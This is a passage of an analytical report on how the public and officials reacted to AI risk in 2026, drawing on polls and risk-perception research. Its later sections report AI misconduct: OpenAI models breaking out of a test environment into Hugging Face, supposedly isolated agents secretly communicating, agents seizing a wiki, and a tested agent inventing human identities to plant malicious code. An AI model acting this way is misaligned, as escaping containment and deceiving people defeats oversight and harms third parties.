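| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many of these people said that nuclear war, pandemics or climate change mattered more, so they were willing to think about mass death. The statement prompted people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but not with climate change. People are also unlikely to write that a subject frightens them too much to think about, and some may have given a more respectable reason instead.

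The answers fit psychological distance better. A danger seems distant, and less pressing, if it is in the future, affects other people or is hard to picture as real. "Not yet" is a clear example. However, someone who thinks a disaster is 30 years away and improbable has an ordinary reason to worry more about scams, which are happening now. Distance adds to the explanation only if people worry less about the danger than its timing and probability justify, and none of these surveys measured whether they do.

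Probability may also help explain why a hazard can score high on dread but rank low among people's worries. The Germans who rated loss of control over AI as very risky seem to have judged how bad it would be rather than how likely it was. When people choose what to worry about, they can also consider whether it will happen.

The third explanation is that people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. Examples of ordinary harm are plentiful. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, an international survey from Melbourne Business School, reports that 43 percent of respondents had experienced or witnessed negative outcomes from AI. According to Seismic, Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, then rose in late August 2025, when the press was covering suicides linked to chatbots.

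But ease of recall does not explain all the rankings. Li and colleagues found that people most often thought of failures such as invented information, but rated failures in how people use AI as more likely. Everyone who read about students handing in essays written by a chatbot called this very likely. The instruction to imagine oneself as the user may have caused some of the difference between the failures people thought of and those they rated most likely. Runaway AI is also one of the easiest dangers to picture, thanks to *The Terminator*, but people lack a real case to remember. Most of Engagious's participants had not heard of the Hugging Face incident.

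The remaining explanation is personal relevance. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and Seismic argues that an AI takeover gives most people nothing to relate to. Yet people do not mainly worry about themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 55 percent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35 percent about its effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent were more concerned for society than for themselves, and only 2 percent were more concerned for themselves. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 also found that far more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than feared for their own jobs.

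Being able to imagine the victim may be enough to move people to act, even when a harm doesn't affect them personally. Messages about children were the second most effective theme among people who had no children. However, Seismic's focus groups complicate its message test results on jobs. Participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely saw it as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

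None of the four explanations covers why people worry more about misuse than about autonomous AI. One reason may be that they think of AI as a tool, which would make its users the source of danger. Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents wrote that AI only does what people program it to do, or that someone could switch it off. Few gave this reason, but they were explaining why they rejected extinction as a priority, not why they feared misuse. The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence against the belief. If the belief affects which risk people worry about more, the 33 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who worried more about autonomous agents should grow as news of such incidents spreads, but there is no earlier result to compare that figure with.

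### Worried when asked, but voting on prices

People can be very concerned about any number of things, but they have to choose when asked to rank them. In an October 2026 poll, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote in the midterm elections. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85 percent named the economy, 84 percent the cost of living, 69 percent health care, 64 percent the Iran war and 35 percent AI. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reports a similar order in Gallup's October survey, with the economy, health care and the Iran war in the lead.

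In AP-NORC's October polling, about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, so roughly 45 percent or more must have wanted this without counting AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote.

AP-NORC's respondents could name many issues, while The Argument's June poll counted only people's top two. The difference between AP-NORC's 35 percent and The Argument's 6 percent is therefore not evidence that AI became more salient over the summer.

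People can want a dreaded hazard strictly regulated while caring more about the price of food, so low salience does not contradict the psychometric approach, but it limits what the approach can forecast. A dread score may indicate how people will answer a question about rogue AI, but not whether they will raise the subject themselves, write to a representative or change their vote.

Public concern about AI seems to have grown most over data centres, which are local and visible. Quinnipiac found that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community in March 2026, and 72 percent in September. This 7-point rise probably reflects a real change, since with samples of about 1,400 and 1,200 people and the design effect used earlier, a difference of about 5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Expectations of harm from AI in daily life did not rise over the same months.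 In March, 72 percent of the opponents gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) also reported growing concern over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. By October, 30 percent of registered voters told Gallup that data centre construction was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran.

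### Does using AI make people calmer?

Prediction 4 was that concern falls as AI becomes familiar, but the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 found that use of AI and negative opinions of it had grown together. The share of people who considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI also rose, from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

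Such trends could easily hide a calming effect. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose by 14 points. Suppose starting to use AI made each new user 20 percentage points less likely to expect more harm than good. Even this large effect would lower the national figure by only 2.8 points (0.14 × 20). The figure actually rose by 11 points, so something else must have pushed it up, but we can't tell from the rise whether using AI calmed anyone.

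Comparisons between individuals seem to give the prediction only mixed support. Civiqs found that the most frequent users, a fairly small group, had highly positive opinions of AI. In the survey by Li and colleagues, users overwhelmingly had positive opinions of what AI can do and of its impact, while most non-users had negative ones. But people can have a positive opinion of AI and still worry about it. In the Rutgers survey, daily users were almost as likely to be worried as everyone else.

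Quinnipiac's March results help to separate the two. They break down the answers by how much people felt they knew about AI.

| | Know a great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Not excited at all about AI | 36% | 24% | 28% | 54% |
| AI will do more good than harm in daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 54% | 53% | 55% | 61% |

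People who felt they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, and also much more likely to expect good from it than people who felt they knew hardly anything. These two groups contain roughly 200 and 265 people, so differences between them of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. The gaps in strong concern and expected good are larger than that, but the gap in expected harm is not. The result on concern needs some caution because Travis M. found no relationship between self-rated knowledge and concern. Still, neither survey suggests that people who say they know more about AI are less concerned.

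Knowing about AI and using it are also associated with different views of it. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. American workers show a similar pattern. In March, 49 percent of white-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 18 percent of blue-collar workers. White-collar workers were more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm (43 against 32 percent), but also more likely to worry that it would make their own jobs obsolete (32 against 22 percent). In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a report on interviews with users of its Claude models, hope and alarm likewise appeared in the same people rather than in separate groups.

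People's opinions of AI could also affect whether they use it. In the survey by Li and colleagues, non-users mentioned developers' collection and use of data more often than users did, and one called generative AI the product of "theft". If someone refuses to use AI for this reason, lack of experience did not make them critical.

Young adults are harder for the prediction to explain. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64 percent of adults born in 1997 or later felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 45 percent of all adults. Yet Gallup found that the share of people aged 18 to 29 who believed AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026, with the largest increase of any age group over the last year. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62 to 75 percent in a year. Familiarity may have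 reassured them about some things, but their overall opinion still got worse.

On the evidence so far, prediction 4 fails for the public as a whole and remains open for individuals, because no survey has followed the same people as they began to use AI. The national trend suggests that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of concern. Users' better opinions of AI are weak evidence that familiarity reduces fear, because users stand out more for the benefits they see than for worrying less. The Italian workers who found generative AI more unknown also did not consider it riskier.

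Using AI makes it more familiar, but this changes only part of the unknown-risk dimension, because a daily user may still feel that scientists do not understand the risks. A report of a model deceiving its testers could make the science seem less certain even to someone who has used chatbots for years. A survey that combines familiarity and scientific understanding into one score could therefore show no change even if AI had come to seem both more familiar and less well understood.

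## How much do trust, politics and values explain?

Few people can check whether anyone understands how an AI system behaves, but they can form an opinion of the people who build it. In 2000, the psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich argued that people who cannot judge a technology rely on their opinion of those in charge of it. Someone who trusts those in charge sees less risk and more benefit, and trust matters most for hazards that people know little about. If this holds for AI, the reaction to a safety finding may depend more on what people already thought of the company than on how frightening or new the behaviour seems.

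Slovic argued in 1993 that people also lose trust faster than they gain it. This can be rational. Suppose a careful AI company has a serious incident in 1 percent of years and a careless one in 20 percent, and someone thinks a company is equally likely to be either. After one incident, the probability that it is careful drops from 50 to about 5 percent. After a year without an incident, it would rise only to 55 percent. Regaining the trust lost in one incident would take about 14 years without another.

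### Distrust of AI companies

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 74 percent of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent had none, and 3 percent had a lot. In the same poll, 73 percent were concerned about AI threatening human survival, so at least 47 percent gave both answers. The trust theory predicts that distrustful people are more likely to be concerned, but the published results do not show whether they were.

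People also want outside checks on AI companies for reasons other than distrust. Eighty-six percent supported making the companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders, at least 10 percent of the public must have both trusted them and supported the standards.

Much of the distrust predated OpenAI's disclosure in July. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), 59 percent of Americans in February had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Semafor reported that only 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in the May survey by Gallup and Bentley University, and Gallup found that this trust had fallen. These questions variously concern company leaders, AI companies and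 businesses in general, so their results do not form a trend. To test Slovic's claim, pollsters would need to repeat the same question after both good and bad news.

People may distrust AI companies' intentions as well as their competence. CBS News found that big majorities thought the companies were promoting AI to gain power and replace workers. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes research that distinguishes trust in how well a technology works from trust in its makers' motives. A company that publishes an embarrassing test result could lose trust in its technology but gain some trust in its motives, because publishing suggests honesty.

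### Trust, perceived risk and support for a ban

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) give the most useful figures on how much trust helps explain perceived risk. They analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults, recruited between May and July 2023 to match the census. To measure perceived risk, the survey asked people how far they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. It also asked how much they trusted governments, AI companies and AI systems such as chatbots.

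Respondents then said whether they supported slowing AI development, and whether they supported bans on advanced AI, such as AI smarter than humans. The table shows how much support changes, in standard deviations, when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. One standard deviation is about 1.6 points on most of these seven-point scales.

| | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
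|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Age, gender, politics and other background characteristics explained only 8 percent of the variance in support for slowing AI and 6 percent for bans, so trust explains a good deal that they don't. But perceived risk was the strongest predictor of both, and accounting for it roughly halved the effects of trust in companies and AI systems on support for slowing AI. Distrust may make AI seem more dangerous and so increase support for slowing it, or people who fear AI may come to distrust those who make it. A general dislike of AI could also produce this pattern, and a one-time survey cannot distinguish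 between these explanations.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people who trust government favour regulation, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of the three questions they used to measure trust were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which someone can believe without trusting government. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the effect fell to 0.09 or less. Before any adjustment, people who trusted government more were less likely to want AI slowed (a correlation of −0.28), because they also tended to trust AI and the companies behind it.

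The study is also relevant to prediction 5, that support for regulation follows dread more than expected harm. Its risk questions are mostly about whether AI may do harm, not how frightening the harm is, so they come closer to measuring expected harm. Expected harm therefore predicts support for restrictions well, but the survey did not measure dread separately, and dread might have predicted support better. The researchers also did not report whether trust mattered more to people who knew little about AI, which is the distinctive part of Siegrist and Cvetkovich's argument.

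### Does one firm's incident hurt them all?

In the experiments by Manoli and colleagues and by Longoni and colleagues, people generalised from one AI system's failure to other AI systems. Prediction 6, that one firm's incident lowers trust in the whole industry, is true only if people also generalise from one company to others, but there is some evidence that they distinguish between AI companies.

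The public evidently judges Anthropic and OpenAI separately. In the May 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of America's most visible brands, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, while Anthropic's partisan gap in 2026 was 1 point.

However, people can rate companies differently and still think worse of all of them after one has an incident. The May ranking would be a good baseline for checking this, but only for companies without an incident of their own that summer, which rules out Anthropic and Meta. Prediction 6 is therefore still untested for companies.

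### Risks that suit people's values

According to cultural cognition, a theory developed by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, differences in values explain why two people can read the same report about a company and disagree about whether to worry. People tend to accept risks that suit their idea of a good society and resist those that threaten it. Individualists, who want people to look after their own welfare without interference, usually favour new technology. Egalitarians, who want more equality between groups, are usually more suspicious of it.

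O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, tested whether this applies to AI. In April and May 2021, they surveyed 3,524 American adults online and 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI. Most of the students worked in technology, though only about 12 percent worked directly in AI. The survey measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk, and techno-scepticism, which includes the belief that new technologies are more about profits than improving lives.

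Participants said whether they thought AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported its use, its "careful management" and government regulation of it. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of linked equations. In this model, values and background characteristics could affect perceived benefit, and all three could affect support. The researchers then removed the effects of the four values to see how much worse the model explained the public's answers.

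| What the model explains | Variance explained without values | Variance explained with values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 13% | 27% |
| AI will benefit society | 11% | 26% |
| Support for using AI | 46% | 47% |
| Support for careful management | 9% | 24% |
| Support for government regulation | 8% | 20% |

Adding values to the model more than doubled how much it explained of perceived benefit and of views on governance. Values added little for views on the use of AI, because perceived benefit already accounted for most of what the model could explain there. But perceived benefit had much less effect on whether people wanted AI managed or regulated. For example, older and more conservative respondents saw less benefit in AI and were less keen on both its use and its regulation. City dwellers and people with higher incomes saw more benefit for themselves and wanted more regulation.

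The technology workers differed from the public in a similar way. On a five-point scale, they supported using AI 1.17 points more than the public did, but their support for government regulation differed by only 0.02 points. They also supported careful management somewhat more.

People who liked AI did not see less need to regulate it, as they would have if they judged everything about AI from one good or bad feeling. They may think that a useful technology is worth making safe. A report of a safety finding could therefore lower the benefit people see in AI without making them want stricter rules. This fits well with the experiment using 400-word articles, in which reading about risks reduced support for developing AI far more than it raised support for regulation.

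Cultural cognition did less well at predicting which values would go with which attitudes. Individualists supported AI more, as expected, but so did egalitarians, even when the question was about autonomous weapons. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians expected automated systems to weaken some social hierarchies, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that such systems can be biased. Risk-averse people were also more supportive, which is hard to explain under almost any theory. Some respondents may tend to agree with any survey statement, though removing the least attentive people changed the results little.

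The study also predates ChatGPT by more than a year. At the time, few people had strong views on AI, and conservatives were more hesitant about it than liberals.

### When Democrats became more worried

Conservatives were still slightly more likely than liberals to favour bans in the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, while the share of Democrats rose by 5, leaving the parties level.

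By early 2026, Democrats were more critical of AI than Republicans on several questions. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results by party for two surveys conducted before OpenAI's disclosure. YouGov asked in May whether AI was developing too fast. The AP-NORC poll asked a similar question from 24 to 28 September, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The last column is positive where more Democrats than Republicans took the critical view.

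| Critical view of AI or its regulation | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | +12 |
| Little or no confidence in US government regulation (Pew Research Center) | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 |
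| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | +22 |
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov) | May 2026 | 77% | 68% | +9 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, in Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | +22 |

The change of government in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the reversal on regulation. Republicans gained confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats lost it. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Both groups seem to have been judging the regulator more than the risks of AI.

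Confidence in companies also shifted by party. Overall, 59 percent of respondents were distrustful in both 2024 and 2026 because opposite shifts in the two parties cancelled out. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI reassured some Republicans, and that young people, who lean towards the Democrats, fear for entry-level jobs. The polls cannot separate the effect of loyalty in the first explanation from that of self-interest in the second.

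The gap on the question about speed was 9 points in May and 22 in September, but the incidents may not have widened it. YouGov used an opt-in panel and AP-NORC a probability sample, and such differences can easily affect the size of the gap. Annenberg had also already found a gap of at least 22 points on regulation in the spring.

Changes in a party gap are hard to measure because they combine the sampling errors of four groups, two parties in each of two surveys. With groups the size of Annenberg's, the gap would have to change by about 10 points to be distinguishable from chance, assuming its two surveys are independent. No pollster seems to have published answers by party to the same question from just before and after 21 July, so nobody can say whether the incidents widened the gap.

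Such a series could help distinguish between the theories. If the incidents frightened people by showing a loss of control, concern should have risen in both parties. If people mainly followed their party's leaders, the gap between the parties should have widened. The parties can move together, as they did on data centres. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new ones rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans.

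The parties also agree on keeping AI under human control, the aim closest to the subject of most safety findings. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give this high priority, along with protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on protecting the environment and on competition with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) covers a Politico poll in which most people took the danger to humanity seriously, but opinion was split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead of China and other rivals.

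Party might therefore affect what people would give up for safety more than whether they see a danger, although one poll found that perceptions of danger also differed by party. In September, YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll from the same month. Many voters who trust neither party on AI may still take their cues from other sources.

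### "Publicity" and "rogue"

Distrust of a company can make its product seem more dangerous, but it can also make people doubt the company's reports of danger. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, some people dismissed the story as advertising. *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist for the technology newsletter Platformer whose fiancé works at Anthropic, collected their replies. One reply called the disclosure a marketing pitch by a company that depends on investors and wants its model to sound powerful.

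In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, experts made a more careful version of the complaint. Heather Ceylan, who heads information security at the software company Box, thought the announcement made both companies look good and let OpenAI show off a frightening ability while appearing responsible. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called it a public relations announcement first and an admission second. He did not doubt the break-in, but he thought the real story was that OpenAI had reduced the guardrails, tested the models in a badly sealed environment and failed to watch them closely enough.

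There is strong evidence that something significant happened. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Platformer points out that OpenAI failed to notice the attack for several days and that law enforcement became involved. METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, found that 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. In less than a week, they left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board that METR studied.

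Other cases also don't fit a publicity motive. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months without disclosing it. Moody also describes an incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell models. An agent the institute was testing invented human identities and used them to try to get malicious code into a public software project.

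The evidence does not refute Ceylan and Hutchins, because a company can still gain from how it presents a real incident. OpenAI had told the model to look for complex ways to attack, as a hacker would, and a flaw in the test environment let it reach the internet. A reader who learns only that an AI "went rogue" misses both facts. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that the phrase shifts the blame from a failed experiment to the model, and that journalists on deadline tend to repeat it.

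The columnist at Platformer replied that OpenAI is responsible for what its models do even though it did not fully control them. Nobody programmed the models to attack Hugging Face, but they had learned through training to reach their objectives, and they went to great lengths to do so. Moody's article rejects the word "rogue" as clickbait that obscures important issues, yet treats the incidents as serious, which shows that people can object to the word without dismissing the danger.

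It is unclear whether the word "rogue" changes whom people blame. Hou and colleagues found little sign in their wording experiment that human-like language affects views of responsibility, but their texts did not describe misbehaviour. Manoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which 513 people read about a human, a corporation or an AI putting others at risk. When harm resulted, participants blamed the AI less than the corporation or the human, perhaps because they were looking for a person to hold responsible. This is mild evidence against Klingebiel's worry that readers will excuse the company, although the experiment did not test the word "rogue".

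The answer matters for prediction 6 because OpenAI's competitors could escape the damage if readers accept Hutchins's account of one reckless company. Readers who think the incident was an advertisement have no reason to become more afraid of AI, no matter how little they trust OpenAI.

Nobody has measured how many people hold each view, and replies to one columnist on the social network Bluesky are a poor guide to public opinion. In a survey experiment, researchers could attribute the same finding to an AI company, a government institute or an independent group, then ask readers whether they believe it, whom they blame and how dangerous they think AI is. If the company's version alarmed readers least, distrust of the industry would be weakening the industry's own warnings.

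## Do policymakers react in the same way as the public?

People who distrust an AI company can complain or stop using its products, but officials can also demand its records or delay its next model. Officials may react as the public does, with a legislator who reads about an escaped AI model feeling the same dread as a voter. They may feel little dread but respond to alarmed voters. Or their decisions may depend mainly on interests and institutions, such as party, industry, rivalry with other countries and the powers their office already has.

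These accounts predict different things. If officials share the public's psychology, frightening findings should affect them even when most voters haven't noticed the findings. If officials respond to public alarm, they should act after it rises and do roughly what people want. If interests and institutions matter most, officials should use the tools they already have, and they may resist things that most people support. Officials' public statements are poor evidence for choosing between these accounts, because a politician who wants to please frightened voters will also sound frightened.

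### Focusing events

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined such events as sudden and fairly rare. They do harm or suggest that greater harm may follow, and the harm falls mainly on one place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of them at about the same time, so neither officials nor industry can settle on an account beforehand.

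The break-in at Hugging Face fits most of this definition. Knowles (2026) reports in *AG Marshall joins 15-state demand for OpenAI records* that OpenAI's models reached only a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials, so the event mattered mainly for what it suggested about the future. It fits the last condition less well, since many people had still not heard of it weeks later.

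Birkland found that an event changes the political agenda more when an organised group is ready to use it. In the United States, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for safer buildings after each earthquake, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes. Such groups often have a proposal long before an event makes people listen to it.

Kahn and Forlini report that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had already called for AI regulation, was among the first in Congress to respond to OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure of the Hugging Face hack. He wanted mandatory independent testing, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported that members of both parties had already introduced a draft bill, the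 Great American AI Act, which would make developers of leading models disclose risks.

An incident can therefore help a proposal that predates it. If Congress passes the Great American AI Act, its supporters may cite the Hugging Face incident, but the incident will have mattered only if it strengthened the bill, sped up its passage or made it more likely to pass.

### When alarm feeds on itself

Some scholars worry that events focus too much attention on the wrong risks. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that alarm can spread because people who know little about a danger take other people's worry as evidence, and their own worry then persuades others. Others keep their doubts to themselves because they don't want to seem callous. Journalists and activists can start the process deliberately, and politicians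 may then regulate a small risk strictly while neglecting larger ones.

Repeated warnings can mislead people who treat them as independent evidence. Suppose someone thinks a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and that an expert is twice as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a safe one. One warning should raise the estimate to 18 percent, and five independent warnings should raise it to 78 percent. But if four of the five experts are only repeating the first, the estimate should still be 18 percent.

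One of Kuran and Sunstein's main examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a buried chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s led to evacuations and helped create an expensive federal programme to clean up waste sites, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence of harm to residents was weak. They wanted regulators to compare risks and weigh costs, and to be better protected from sudden surges of public feeling.

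Slovic had already given the main reply in his 1987 article, where he argued that lay judgements of risk include legitimate concerns that experts' assessments leave out. Deaths per year, for example, do not show whether the victims chose the risk, or whether the people who profited from it were the ones exposed. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues argued similarly against Sunstein that people who disagree about a risk often disagree about values, so a panel of experts that dismisses the public's fears as mistakes may also dismiss the public's values.

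This reply applies to the values behind people's fears, but not to their factual errors. Someone can reasonably object to AI systems acting without permission, even if those systems never kill anyone. But if the same person believes that 700 AI agents attacked a hospital, when they attacked a technology company, that belief is wrong whatever the person's values are.

So far, AI seems a poor example of a cascade. Polls found no jump in concern after OpenAI's disclosure. In September, many executives and officials warned of danger within days of one another, which looks more like a cascade, but not all of them were repeating one another, since METR had published new evidence only weeks earlier. Cascades can also spread calm, and a real danger can go unregulated if each legislator takes the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

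Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would keep out smaller competitors (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). His accusation resembles Kuran and Sunstein's argument, and would mean that the companies start the cascade. It could explain why they publicise warnings, but not why Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

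### What officials thought before the incidents

The best surveys of American officials are several years old. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and 504 in spring 2023, after it had.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all officials | 56% | 74% |
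| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is almost certainly real, since even a difference of about 6 points would be unlikely to arise by chance in samples of this size. The officials became more pessimistic and more favourable to regulation without any major misalignment incident. The arrival of a powerful new product seems to have been enough to shift their views, though Hatz and colleagues note that they cannot rule out other influences during that year.

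The officials' worries resembled the public's. Eighty-three percent expected AI to increase surveillance and 69 percent expected more misinformation, both of which involve people misusing AI. They were also no more confident than many voters. Fifty-two percent felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and only 30 percent felt adequately informed. This supports the account in which officials share the public's psychology and also rely on feelings or trust when they know little about a technology.

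State legislators had similar views earlier. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey from December 2021 and early 2022 in which 65 percent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately and 73 percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. Neither result differed much between the parties. But only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part, and those who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

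The parties disagreed more about what to do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight or self-regulation by industry. Republicans also thought it more important to listen to private companies than Democrats did. Legislators in both parties perceived the risk similarly but responded according to their party's usual view of government, which fits the account based on interests and institutions.

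Jacobson and colleagues also studied how individual bills passed. In 2019, Idaho considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, but when this met resistance, they argued instead that nobody could see how it worked. The amended bill passed unanimously. Two years later, a Colorado bill about discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

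Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily on a problem that seems new than on one that revives an old dispute. Loss of control over AI is new in this sense, so it could win support from both parties. But its novelty would then help because the parties have not yet taken positions on it, rather than because new dangers frighten legislators more.

### Stories and statistics

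If officials think about risk as the public does, a vivid story should attract their attention at least as well as a dry fact sheet. In late 2021, two of the same researchers, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, tested this by working with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story about AI, some expert information, and a control group only background on the think tank. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* describes one of the stories, which was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

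The researchers recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that engagement was 34 percent higher with the stories than in the control group and 28 percent higher with expert information. These are relative increases, so if 10 percent of the control group had responded, 13.4 percent would have responded to the stories and 12.8 percent to the expert information. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Emails about ethics also worked as well as emails about economic and technological competition.

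The experiment measured attention, not support for a law, and the person who clicked on a link may have been an assistant rather than the legislator. None of the emails was designed to frighten, so the experiment cannot show whether dread influences legislators. But it is evidence against the idea that officials listen only to experts when the subject is technical.

Other research suggests that the value of stories depends on the subject. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use. By contrast, Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies, so a story may attract attention and still fail to persuade.

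A Danish experiment tested more directly what politicians want to know. In *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, Senninger and Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 political candidates and offered each a tailored report. The reports emphasised public concern about a problem, attention from rival parties, news stories or statistics. *Why Politicians Click*, a summary of the study, reports that statistics and public opinion drew the most interest. This fits the idea that politicians respond to public alarm, but it suggests that a striking news story about AI may interest them less than evidence that voters care about the issue.

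*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that state legislators follow both their constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans influence them most. A national poll gives everyone equal weight, so it could miss a rise in concern among the few thousand people a legislator hears from.

### Which responses were already under way?

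The dates show that several of the best-known official actions on AI in 2026 began before the incidents they seemed to respond to. After an incident, almost anything the government does about AI can look like a reaction to it.

| Official action | Date in 2026 | Under way before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July? |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential order on testing AI models' hacking ability | Early June | Yes |
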